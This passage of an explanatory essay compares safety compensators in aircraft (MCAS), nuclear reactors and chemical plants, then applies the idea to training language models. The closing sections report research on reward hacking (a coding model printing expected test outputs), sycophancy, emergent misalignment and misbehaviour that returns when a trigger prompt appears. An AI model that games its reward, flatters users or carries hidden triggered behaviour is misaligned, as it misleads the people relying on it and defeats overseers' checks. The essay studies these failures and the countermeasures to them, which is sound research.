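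The rating depended on Boeing's assumption, which was consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, immediately trim it out and, if it continued, follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing was therefore relying on the pilots to compensate for a failure of MCAS, which was itself a compensator. In the simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser at the same rate and for as long as MCAS would have, and observed how test pilots responded. It did not simulate the sensor fault that could cause the movement.

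This omission mattered because the same fault made the pilots' task harder. On both accident flights, the false reading also activated the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and triggered warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The crew had to interpret these warnings while the nose kept dropping. In a fault tree, an accident requires both an unwanted activation and a failure to correct it in time, and the sensor fault belongs under both. An analyst who multiplied the chance of a sensor fault by the chance that an undistracted pilot would fail to respond would underestimate the risk, just as with the vessel's shared thermometer. Under the CNSC's design guidance, an event should not disable the equipment that has to deal with it, and for an aircraft the same reasoning has to include the crew's attention.

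The NTSB studied three flights with the fault, and the crews responded differently on each. On the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before the crash, the captain switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off for good. The crew then trimmed by hand and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also appears to have switched off the electric trim, but the stabiliser was still out of position, and they had to keep pulling on the controls. The data suggest that the electric trim was on again about half a minute before the crash, and that another automatic movement pushed the nose down. These flights show that it was not safe to assume pilots would respond promptly and uniformly, but three are too few to estimate how often pilots would fail, especially since investigators examined them because two had crashed. The NTSB based these findings on preliminary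 accident reports. It warned that manufacturers and regulators were still using the same assessment process for other aircraft.

An analyst using STPA would have started from the stabiliser command and asked when lowering the nose is dangerous. The obvious answers are when the nose is not too high, and when the pilots have just corrected the last movement. Identifying these cases does not require a detailed theory of sensor failure. This is easy to say after the crashes, however, and STPA does not guarantee that an analyst would have given those answers enough weight beforehand.

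Boeing's redesign compares the two sensors, allows one activation for each genuine rise in the angle, and limits the stabiliser movement so that pilots can always overcome it with the control column. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the board asked Boeing, as part of the review, to explain how its hazard assessments for the whole aircraft and for individual systems fitted together, and how it used an analysis of single and multiple failures to check them from the bottom up. The board also required the final fault trees for MCAS and accepted a complete system safety assessment dated August 2020.

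### Conditions for relying on a compensator

Before engineers set a reliability target for a compensator or choose how much authority to give it, they have to decide whether it is more dangerous for it to fail to act or to act when it shouldn't. A CANDU reactor depends on its rods falling when a pipe breaks, while an unnecessary shutdown mostly costs money. The 737 MAX could usually fly without MCAS but could not safely withstand repeated false activations. More authority makes a shutdown system safer, provided that it does not make operators reluctant to use it, but in MCAS it increased the harm that one bad reading could do.

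In both cases, the system's safety also depends on what happens after the compensator fails. If people or other equipment are supposed to take over, engineers need evidence from tests that reproduce the fault and all its side effects. When designers extend the compensator to new operating states, they have to repeat the analysis with assumptions that fit those states. The CNSC requires a worst-case power coefficient for every permitted state. Boeing returned to its simulator after the 2016 change, but the test still left out the sensor fault.

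No CANDU reactor has yet had the large pipe break that determines how fast it must be able to shut down, so confidence in the design rests on calculations and tests of the parts. The tests are good evidence that the rods will fall and the valves will open, but weaker evidence that the two shutdown systems won't fail together.

It is hard to show by testing that two safety systems fail independently. If a system passes 3,000 realistic tests without a failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000. To show in the same way that two systems fail together on fewer than 1 demand in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 joint tests, which would take more than 5,700 years at one a week. Engineers have to argue from the design instead, by finding and removing shared causes of failure, and this works only for causes that someone has thought of. *Safety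 Systems* gives possible overlooked causes as a reason for separating a CANDU reactor's safety systems into two groups.

Diversity reduces the problem but has drawbacks. The CNSC warns that unlike equipment can complicate operation and maintenance, and that the second type may be less reliable than the first. Diversity can also hide similarities in materials, manufacture or support services. Recent CANDUs use software in both shutdown systems, and their designers keep the two groups of programmers strictly separate. That prevents one group from copying the other's mistake, but both may still find the same part of the task difficult. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave 27 programmers the same specification and had them work separately. The resulting programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.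 The same problem arises when AI models check one another.

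## Should the self-reinforcing effect be removed instead?

Engineers can remove the self-reinforcing effect, or make it much smaller, and so avoid having to prove that two safety systems fail independently. Chemical engineers call this approach inherently safer design. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company ICI, summed it up in the title of a 1978 article, "What you don't have, can't leak". Four years earlier, an explosion had killed 28 people at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, that held tonnes of hot, flammable liquid under pressure.

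The argument for removing the self-reinforcing effect is that it eliminates the need for a compensator, which can fail, be switched off, or become too weak if the hazard grows. Removal is therefore preferable wherever it is practicable.

The 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, supports this argument. Water entered a tank of about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a toxic liquid, and started a reaction that sped up as it released heat. Refrigeration would have slowed the reaction, but the plant had shut it off months earlier. The flare that should have burned escaping gas was out of service, and the equipment for neutralising the gas could not handle a release that large. Thousands of people died. Kletz pointed out that the plant made methyl isocyanate only to use it up in the next step, so storing it was convenient but not essential.

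The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, later advised designers to try four strategies before adding protective equipment: use less of a dangerous material, replace it, handle it under milder conditions, or simplify the plant. The first strategy would help the chemical vessel described earlier tolerate a loss of cooling. Heat generation depends on the vessel's volume and heat removal on its surface area, so halving every dimension halves ψ, the ratio that determines whether a steady temperature exists. The original vessel, with ψ starting at 0.25, could lose 32 per cent of its cooling before it ran away, while the smaller vessel, starting at 0.125, could lose 66 per cent.

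The smaller vessel also holds only an eighth as much. To make the same amount of product, the owner would need eight vessels, with eight sets of pipes and valves that could leak, or eight times as many batches. The argument for removal therefore holds only if the change does not create a hazard as large as the one it removes. Refrigerator manufacturers created such a hazard when they replaced toxic and flammable refrigerants with chlorofluorocarbons, which were safe in a kitchen but damaged the ozone layer.

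### What nuclear regulators require

Nuclear regulators do not require designers to remove every self-reinforcing effect. The main American rule on the subject is Criterion 11, "Reactor inherent protection", of the NRC's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*. While a reactor is producing power, its "prompt inherent nuclear feedback characteristics" must, on balance, work against any rapid increase in reactivity.

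The criterion applies to the net effect, so it permits a positive component if negative ones outweigh it. The word "inherent" means that designers cannot count control rods or shutdown systems towards the total, and "prompt" limits the total to effects that act quickly. The criterion does not set a minimum size for the total, so a core whose large positive and negative effects nearly cancel could satisfy it, as could one in which negative feedback dominates.

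It is less clear how the criterion applies to a CANDU, in which the fuel's prompt feedback is slightly negative but boiling coolant adds reactivity within about a second. In 1993, while reviewing the CANDU 3 and a sodium-cooled design, NRC staff concluded that a positive void coefficient should not necessarily disqualify a reactor, but that applicants should analyse accidents in which shutdown is delayed or fails.

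The international requirements are worded differently. Workshop slides from the IAEA (2015) quote a rule that the neutron distribution in the core "shall be inherently stable" and that designers must minimise the demands on the control system. This rule concerns whether power stays evenly spread, so a core can satisfy it and still gain power when its coolant boils. The slides also recommend controlling power through both the core's inherent characteristics and the control and shutdown systems. The IAEA's guide to core design applies to light-water reactors and, in general, to heavy-water reactors such as the CANDU. It lists reactivity feedback among the factors that a safety analysis should cover.

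The Canadian rules are the most permissive about the effect, since they allow coefficients of either sign. An American designer has to show that the inherent effects add up to a negative total, while a Canadian designer may rely on engineered systems to compensate for a positive one.

It may soon be easier to depart from the American rule. A designer who wants to deviate from one of the general criteria currently needs a formal exemption. On 1 July 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed a broad revision of its licensing rules, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which would let the designer justify the deviation in the licence application instead. The agency says it would review the justification just as it does now. The proposal would reword Criterion 28, on reactivity limits, but does not single out Criterion 11.

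The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's independent technical adviser, supports the proposal but sees a risk of new vulnerabilities. Its *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) states that in some microreactors (very small reactors), an increase in reactivity without a shutdown could be much worse than a loss of cooling. The committee found the draft siting guidance unclear about whether applicants have to assess such events. Applicants who assessed only the loss of cooling could miss the accident for which inherent feedback matters most.

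### The EBR-II tests

The best-known evidence that inherent feedback can replace an emergency shutdown comes from Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), a small sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho. On 3 April 1986, its operators ran two tests, both starting from full power. In one they stopped the pumps that drove sodium through the core, and in the other they stopped the flow that carried heat to the steam plant. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden et al., 1987) reports that the reactor shut itself down both times, without damage or any action by the operators.

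When the pumps stop, the sodium spends longer in the core and gets hotter. The hotter core expands, more neutrons escape, and the chain reaction slows. But as the power falls, the fuel cools, which adds some reactivity back. In EBR-II this effect was small because the fuel was a metal alloy. Metal conducts heat so well that the fuel was not much hotter than the sodium around it and had little excess heat to lose.

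A simple calculation shows how much the sodium entering EBR-II's core had to warm to stop the chain reaction after the loss of the steam plant. Engineers often measure reactivity in dollars, and one dollar is enough to make a reactor prompt critical. Reducing EBR-II from full power to zero added about 0.30 dollars of reactivity, and each degree Celsius of warming in the incoming sodium removed about 0.0072 dollars. (*Predicted and measured response of the EBR-II plant to large steam pressure* prints 0.0022, but this does not match its own figure of 0.004 dollars per degree Fahrenheit.) The sodium therefore had to warm by 0.30/0.0072, or about 42 °C. The paper reports an actual rise of about 45 °C, after the flow to the steam plant had dropped below 1 per cent in about three minutes. The temperature at the top of the core fell from the start.

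The loss of pumping was more severe, to a degree that depended on how quickly the pumps slowed down. The table shows the peak temperatures that Planchon and colleagues predicted for the hottest fuel cladding, the steel tube around the fuel, in three full-power tests. These are predictions with an allowance for uncertainty, not measurements.

| Time for the pumps to stop | Predicted peak cladding temperature |
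|---|---|
| 600 s | 604 °C |
| 300 s | 672 °C |
| 95 s | 802 °C |

The usual limit for an event that operators expect occasionally was 715 °C. The 95-second test simulated a complete loss of outside power. To justify it, the team heated fuel in furnaces and ran one assembly in the reactor at a high temperature until its cladding failed. They concluded that the fuel could withstand the test's higher temperature for a short time. During the test, the sodium temperatures measured near the top of the core agreed well with the predictions.

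The team engineered the 95 seconds by modifying the pump drives so that each motor and generator stayed connected and their stored momentum kept the pump turning. The reactor's inherent feedback depended on this machinery for time to act. According to the team's analysis, if the pumps had stopped quickly while the reactor was at high power, it would have needed an emergency shutdown to stay within its limits.

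In the 1986 tests, the operators bypassed the normal shutdown signals for a loss of flow, but they added a special automatic shutdown that would have acted if the core had become too hot. Idaho National Laboratory's *1986 Integral Fast Reactor Safety Demonstration* inaccurately describes this as taking the shutdown systems out of service. The operators also cut power to the control rod motors, because withdrawing a rod could easily have overpowered the feedback. The feedback was strong enough for the two accidents tested, but not for every accident that could happen in the same reactor.

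Even so, the tests answered an old objection that nobody could prove inherent safety by experiment without risking the reactor. The team ran 19 loss-of-flow tests, starting at 16.7 per cent power, and compared measurements with predictions before moving to harsher conditions. They also found that small changes in flow and temperature reliably predicted how the reactor would behave in the full-power tests. CANDU operators cannot test their reactors' response to a large pipe break in this way.

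EBR-II produced only about 20 megawatts of electricity, and its results do not transfer to every fast reactor. Planchon and colleagues expected metal-fuelled reactors of all sizes to behave similarly, but oxide-fuelled ones to do much less well. Oxide conducts heat poorly, so the fuel runs hotter and adds more reactivity as it cools when power falls. The tests show that an inherent compensator can substitute for an added one in some accidents, but they are not evidence for removal in Kletz's sense.

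### Hazards of negative feedback

As Snell warned, negative feedback adds power when the coolant gets colder. Based on the figures above, sodium entering EBR-II's core 10 °C colder than usual would have raised the power by about a quarter, if the coefficients had stayed the same.

In a pressurised water reactor, a broken steam pipe can cause this kind of cooling. Steam rushes out, and the remaining water in the steam generator boils harder and takes more heat from the water that flows through the core. Suppose each degree of cooling adds 0.5 milli-k of reactivity, a plausible value late in the life of a fuel load. Cooling the water by 30 °C then adds 15 milli-k, about as much as a CANDU with fresh fuel gains by losing all its coolant. The water takes far longer to cool than a CANDU takes to lose its coolant, so the control rods have time to drop. But the rods have to absorb enough neutrons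 to keep the reactor shut down as the cooling continues.

If a valve in the main steam line of a boiling water reactor suddenly closes, pressure rises and bubbles in the core collapse into liquid. The liquid slows more neutrons, and power surges. Designers limit how fast the pressure can rise and provide systems that end the surge before it damages the fuel. A reactor therefore needs an added compensator even when its void coefficient is favourable.

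Unlike a runaway, these surges are limited, because higher power warms the water and makes new bubbles, which push power back down. After a steam pipe breaks, power tends towards the level at which the core produces as much heat as the leak removes. That level may still damage the fuel, but positive feedback would provide no such limit. Moderate negative feedback is therefore preferable to positive feedback of the same size.

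### What redesigned reactors gave up

The Advanced CANDU Reactor (ACR, later the ACR-1000) is the clearest attempt to remove the self-reinforcing effect from the CANDU. Its fuel channels were closer together, so the core held less heavy water and relied more on the ordinary water in the channels to slow neutrons. Losing that water therefore weakened the chain reaction. The absorber in the centre of each fuel bundle weakened it further, because more slow neutrons reached the absorber once the water around the fuel was gone.

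These changes wasted neutrons, so the ACR needed slightly enriched fuel instead of natural uranium. Its owners would have depended on enrichment plants, which the original CANDU had avoided. In return, the fuel would have lasted longer and the plant would have needed much less heavy water. The designers still kept two fast shutdown systems, because a reactor has to survive accidents other than a loss of coolant. No one built an ACR, so there is no operating experience to show whether the tradeoff was worthwhile.

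A smaller change was possible in existing reactors. In Ontario in the 2000s, Bruce Power tested slightly enriched fuel bundles with an absorber in the centre, but did not convert its reactors to them. Soviet engineers had a stronger reason to act after Chernobyl. They cut the RBMK's void coefficient from about 4.7 to 0.7 times the delayed neutron fraction, but it remained positive.

In sodium-cooled reactors, the sodium slows neutrons slightly. If it boils away, the neutrons stay faster and each fission produces more neutrons, which raises reactivity. Losing the sodium also lets more neutrons escape, which lowers reactivity. Escape matters more in a small core like EBR-II's, but in the middle of a large core few neutrons are near enough to an edge to escape, so boiling there raises reactivity overall. Designers can make the net effect smaller or negative by flattening the core, or by putting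 a deep layer of sodium above it so that more neutrons escape upwards when this layer boils.

A core that leaks more neutrons needs more fissile material and often a wider, more expensive vessel. It can also lose reactivity faster as its fuel burns, in which case designers have to start each cycle with more excess reactivity and hold it down with control rods. Accidentally withdrawing a rod then adds more reactivity. The EBR-II team ruled out this accident by cutting the power to the rod motors, because the inherent feedback could not have dealt with it. The French ASTRID design used a layered core and a sodium layer to make the total effect negative, but boiling confined to the middle of the core could still add reactivity. France stopped the project in 2019 without building the reactor.

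In both designs, engineers more than offset the positive contribution instead of eliminating it. The new balance was safer if coolant was lost, but it still depended on the state of the core and the accuracy of the calculations.

### What still divides the two sides

Supporters of the CANDU design can reply that the reactor would still need shutdown systems without the void effect, as every power reactor does. The CANDU's systems are much stronger than a large pipe break requires. The void effect is also limited, because a reactor can lose only as much coolant as it contains. Operators test the shutdown equipment throughout the plant's life, whereas a redesigned core would bring new fuel, new calculations and accidents that engineers have less experience with.

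A calculation supports this reply. Suppose a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of operation. If each shutdown system is unavailable 10⁻⁴ of the time and 5 per cent of the failures are shared, both are unavailable about 5 × 10⁻⁶ of the time. A pipe break with both systems unavailable would then happen about once in two billion years. Even if every failure were shared, it would happen only once in 100 million years.

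Opponents can accept this arithmetic but reject the conclusion, because the calculation assumes that the pipe break is independent of the shutdown failures. Suppose that an earthquake strong enough to break the pipe happens once in 100,000 years and has a 1 per cent chance of disabling both shutdown systems. The pipe break and both shutdown failures would then happen together once in 10 million years, 200 times as often as first estimated. Weekly tests under normal conditions give engineers little information about that 1 per cent chance. Whether they should estimate it at 1 per cent or 0.001 per cent depends on structural analysis, and on whether analysts have thought of every way the earthquake could affect both systems.

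American rules already limit how far applicants can rely on a calculation of this kind. Under the draft guidance that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed, applicants normally need not analyse an event that starts an accident if it is expected less than once in a million years. But a separate regulation still requires them to analyse certain events in which the reactor fails to shut down. In that analysis, a reactor whose power falls when it loses coolant has an advantage over a CANDU, however good the CANDU's test record is.

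The other disagreement is about what counts as practicable. The IAEA's *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* aims for "the highest standards of safety that can reasonably be achieved", which allows cost to be considered. Designers of a new reactor can still change the spacing of the fuel channels, and anyone who proposes a large positive void coefficient should have to explain why a smaller one would cost too much or create a worse hazard. In an operating CANDU, the spacing is fixed, and the realistic choices are different fuel, better shutdown systems or closure. The case for removal is therefore much stronger for a new reactor than for an old one, even if both have the same coefficient.

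## Counterweights inside AI training

Developers who train a language model by reward could, in principle, remove the self-reinforcing effect at its source by correcting the proxy reward until no flawed answer scored higher than a good one. In practice, they cannot find every flaw in the reward, so they accept some error and add a mechanism to counteract its effects.

Even a small error matters because training multiplies it. Suppose a coding model cheats on 1 task in 1,000 by writing a program that just prints the answers the tests expect. Because cheating scores well, each round of training multiplies the odds of cheating by 1.5. The model cheats on about 5.5 per cent of tasks after 10 rounds, 77 per cent after 20 and 99.5 per cent after 30. The growth is nearly exponential at first, as in dx/dt = ax, and slows only because the rate cannot exceed 100 per cent.

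### The KL penalty

A common counterweight is a charge for moving away from the model as it was before reward-based training. The algorithm maximises

E[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀),

where E[r] is the average proxy reward, π the model in training, π₀ the reference model and β the price of moving away from it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two models are:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)].

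The sum runs over all possible answers y. It is zero if each answer has the same probability under both models, and it is measured in nats.

The best model under this objective gives each answer its probability under the reference model multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. This shifts probability towards answers with high reward. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) derives the same form with a safety cost subtracted from the reward. Suppose the reference model gives an honest answer 99 per cent of the time and a flattering one 1 per cent of the time, and the proxy reward for flattery is 2 points higher.

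| β | Factor for the flattering answer, e^(2/β) | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.7 per cent |
| 1 | 7.4 | 6.9 per cent |
| 0.5 | 55 | 36 per cent |
| 0.2 | 22,000 | 99.6 per cent |

The frequency of flattery levels off because the penalty for each further step grows as the model moves away from its starting point, while the reward for flattery stays at 2 points. The penalty therefore cancels part of the pressure to flatter without removing its cause.

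The penalty acts quickly enough, since the algorithm applies it in the same update as the reward. Whether it is strong enough depends on the size of the reward error. With β at 1, an advantage of 4 points instead of 2 raises flattery to 36 per cent, and an advantage of 10 points raises it to 99.6 per cent. The penalty is also imprecise, because it measures any change, harmful or not. If a carefully reasoned answer started at 1 per cent and scored 2 points more than the usual one, the penalty would hold it to 6.9 per cent as well.

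*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when training optimizes too strongly for an imperfect reward. Human ratings were too expensive, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used its judgements to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then trained language models to score well on the proxies.

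The gold reward rose at first and then fell, although the proxy reward kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed

R = d(α − γ ln d),

where α and γ are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/γ − 1), and beyond that point further training makes the model worse. A similar curve fitted best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The team chose that curve using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000, which makes it more than a description of results already known. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

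Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty made training settle earlier but did not improve the gold reward at any given distance from the original model. They compared its effect to stopping the training early. The penalty also raised the proxy reward at a given distance, which widened the gap between apparent and true performance. They warned that the result might be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty helps only developers who know roughly where to stop.

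How far training should move a model depends on how much its reward model has learned about people's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculated this limit for a reward model that has learned from M comparisons between pairs of answers. The achievable gain grows roughly as √min{ln M, K}, where K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K passes about ln M, moving the model further adds no true reward and risks over-optimisation. The formula closely fitted their experiments, which used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons.

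Extra safety takes many more comparisons, because the useful distance grows only with the logarithm of their number. Doubling the number of comparisons adds about 0.7 nats. In the simplest case, where every answer compared is relevant to every prompt, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by about a quarter.

### Rare but enormous errors

Aouad and colleagues' theory assumes that true rewards follow a bell curve, so extreme values are very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that a KL penalty can fail completely if the errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows.

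For example, if the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t², one answer in a million has an error above 1,000. A model that gives such answers 1 per cent of the time gains at least 10 points of average proxy reward and moves only about 0.08 nats from the reference model. With errors above a million, it needs only 1 such answer in 100,000 to gain the same 10 points, and it moves only about 0.00015 nats. Even with β at 1,000, the penalty would be 0.15 points. The extra reward comes entirely from error, so the answers are no better than before.

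If the chance of an error larger than t is e^(−t), the same manoeuvre requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats, however extreme the errors are. Kwa and colleagues proved that with light-tailed errors like these, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in proxy reward. They also proved that weakening the penalty can then raise true quality without limit if the errors are independent of quality and quality has a light tail but no upper bound. They thought real errors probably violate the independence assumption.

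In tests of two open reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one set of random inputs gave an ambiguous result. The tests also included a search for inputs with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1 per cent of the time would have moved the model more than 13 nats for a gain of less than 0.03 points, so it was not an efficient exploit. The evidence covers only two fairly small reward models, and the proof does not show that training would find the disastrous answers even where they exist. Developers can rule out this failure by capping the reward.

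### Penalties that rise when a limit is exceeded

A KL penalty treats all change alike, but developers can also penalise a particular harm. They choose a measure of that harm, such as the average harmfulness score that another network gives the model's answers, and set a limit L for it. The algorithm then maximises the average reward minus λ(C − L), where C is the current value of the measure and λ is a weight called a Lagrange multiplier. The weight rises after each update in which C exceeds L and falls, though never below zero, when C is under the limit, so developers don't have to guess the right weight in advance.

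However, the penalty multiplier λ takes time to rise. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that the usual rule for updating λ is what control engineers call integral control, because λ adds up past violations. In one of their examples, a simulated robot's cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training, with the multiplier lagging the cost by a quarter of a cycle.

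A simplified model shows why. Let x be the amount by which the cost exceeds its limit, and m the amount by which the penalty's push exceeds what would hold the cost steady at the limit:

dx/dt = ax − m

dm/dt = cx

Substituting e^(rt) gives r² − ar + c = 0. If a is zero, the cost swings above and below its limit indefinitely. If a is positive, the swings grow, and raising c only makes them faster. With a = 0.02 and c = 0.04, a cycle takes about 31 training steps and each swing is 37 per cent larger than the one before.

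The remedy is to make the penalty depend on the current violation as well as on accumulated past violations. This adds −hx to the first equation, and the swings die out if h is greater than a. With h at 0.1, each swing is just over a quarter the size of the last. Stooke and colleagues added such a term and another that depends on how fast the cost is changing. Together with the accumulated violations, these terms make up a proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, a standard industrial design. In their robot example, the controller damped the oscillations and greatly reduced the violations.

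Later results are less consistent. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and ordinary multipliers, even after considerable tuning. *LOCU* (2026) applied PID multipliers to several limits at once and found that they tracked the limits fairly stably only in a narrow range of settings. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ordinary multipliers still lag behind rapid changes in a model's behaviour.

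*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the method to a language model. The experiment started from a model trained with λ fixed at 2, then let λ adjust for 20 steps, which took less than an hour. The multiplier rose while the cost was above the limit and fell once the cost was below it. Loosening the limit made the model's answers more helpful and less harmless. Twenty steps are too few to show whether the cost would have kept oscillating.

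The speed of adjustment also affects how well a language model does its main task. In a ranking task in *Every Sample Counts* (2026), updating the multipliers a thousand times more slowly reduced a standard measure of ranking quality from 0.711 to 0.488. One way to avoid the lag is to fix the penalty's weight in advance, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) does with a penalty that applies only when expected harm exceeds its limit. The developer then has to choose a weight large enough for the worst case.

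An adjustable multiplier can discourage harm more strongly than a KL penalty with a fixed β, because it can keep rising until the harm no longer increases the total reward. But it only changes what training rewards, so it cannot block an individual action. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compared such a penalty with a hard override in simulated machines. By design, the override allowed no violations of the hard safety limit. With the penalty, the violation rate for a simulated drone was 35 per cent in the best saved version and 59 per cent in the final one. A language model might have different rates, but its developers face the same choice between discouraging an output and blocking it.

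Precision depends on what the cost measures. A limit on average harm allows a model to behave badly in a few situations if it behaves well elsewhere. For example, if one question in twenty is medical, a model can give harmful answers to 20 per cent of medical questions and still meet a 1 per cent limit, as long as its other answers are harmless. As with the KL penalty, the harmful answers may still earn a higher proxy reward, so the pressure to produce them returns if developers remove the multiplier and continue training.

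### Preventative steering

Developers can also supply the unwanted trait themselves during training, so that the model has less of it to learn. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed one such method, preventative steering, in *Persona vectors* (2025). A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and a trait such as sycophancy corresponds roughly to a direction in which these numbers can shift. Developers add a shift in that direction while they fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller dataset), and remove it afterwards.

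Suppose, as a simplification, that the training data push a model toward 10 units of sycophancy. If the added shift supplies 6 units, training builds only the other 4 into the model, and these remain once the shift is removed. If the shift supplies 12, training builds in −2 units. The shift offsets the pressure to learn the trait but leaves the sycophantic examples in the data. It acts without delay, but its strength is hard to match to a pressure that nobody has measured.

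Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested the method on three models in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned the models on data that taught either sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts), which brought the trait to between 89 and 100 per cent on their scale. They then repeated the training with increasingly strong steering. The last two columns show how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test.

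| Model and trait | Trait with strongest steering | Compliance without steering | Compliance with strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | 28% | 8% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 60% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, sycophancy | 76% | 48% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hallucination | 95% | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 77% | 72% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, hallucination | 70% | 91% | 6% |

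Steering against hallucination affected refusals of harmful requests more than it affected hallucination. The increase in refusals was welcome but unintended. Much of it may have reversed damage from the hallucination data, since models trained on those data without steering complied with harmful requests far more often. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, and their direction varied between safety tests. For the larger Qwen model, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42 to 59 per cent on one test, while the score for harmful answers on another fell from 67 to 61 per cent.

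The models' general knowledge and the coherence of their answers hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the side effects. Each figure comes from a single training run without error estimates, so the small differences are unreliable. The large drops in compliance after hallucination steering are more convincing because they appeared in all three models.

### Inoculation prompting

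In inoculation prompting, developers explicitly instruct a model to produce the unwanted behaviour during training. If the training examples contain programs that cheat on tests, developers add an instruction to each prompt telling the model to cheat. They leave this instruction out when people use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that this works by making the behaviour less surprising. In the simplest case, an example's push on the model is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives to the example's answer. If an unprompted model would cheat with probability 0.001, the push is 0.999. If the instruction raises that probability to 0.9, the push falls to 0.1, so training changes the model much less even though the examples still contain cheating.

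In one experiment, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on answers that were half in Spanish and half in French. The trained model answered in Spanish about 60 per cent of the time. When they inoculated the model by adding the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish training examples, it reliably answered in French.

They also tested inoculation against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training almost eliminated the broader misbehaviour, but the models still wrote insecure code when the instruction was absent.

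Another team, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), worked on the method at the same time and published under the same main title. They tested it on cheating in code, sycophancy, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Even when every coding example was a cheat, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with either of the two best instructions solved more problems correctly than it had before training.

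Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally protected better against it. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases, and in the fifth no instruction drew out any cheating. This gives developers a rough way to check in advance how strongly an instruction will protect. Precision is a greater problem. In the sycophancy test, replacing "Behave" with "Respond" in an instruction to behave as though the user's solution was right made it much less effective. Inoculation also made one model worse at following instructions when the researchers applied it to harmless discussion data.

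Both teams used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates fixed examples, so their experiments lacked the self-reinforcing loop of reinforcement learning. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied inoculation with that loop present. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), they found that inoculation substantially reduced emergent misalignment in production reinforcement learning, where models learned to exploit flaws in the reward for coding tasks. They inoculated the model by telling it that such exploits were allowed, which changes what else the model learns when it is rewarded for an exploit, though the flaws remain and exploits still earn reward.

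### Behaviour that returns with a cue

The unwanted behaviour may survive inoculation and reappear when a prompt resembles the one used in training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. When asked its name in the format of those 90 answers, the model claimed to be Hitler 31 per cent of the time. They then trained ten models with the inoculating instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of these gave that answer at most 1 per cent of the time without an instruction.

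With the instruction restored, the inoculated models (excluding one in which the inoculation had failed) claimed to be Hitler almost every time, far more often than the model without inoculation. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", produced the same claim at substantial rates. A second inoculation instruction worked better, and only prompts very close to it triggered the behaviour, so the size of the problem depends heavily on wording.

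Anthropic's models presumably learned from their own answers, whereas these experiments used answers from other sources. Dubiński and colleagues therefore trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers that it had written itself under the inoculation instruction. When they restored the exact instruction, it misbehaved in 11.6 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions, compared with 21.6 per cent for a version trained on another model's answers. Similar or opposite instructions no longer had any effect. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. These results suggest the effect may be weaker in production training, but they do not show that it is absent.

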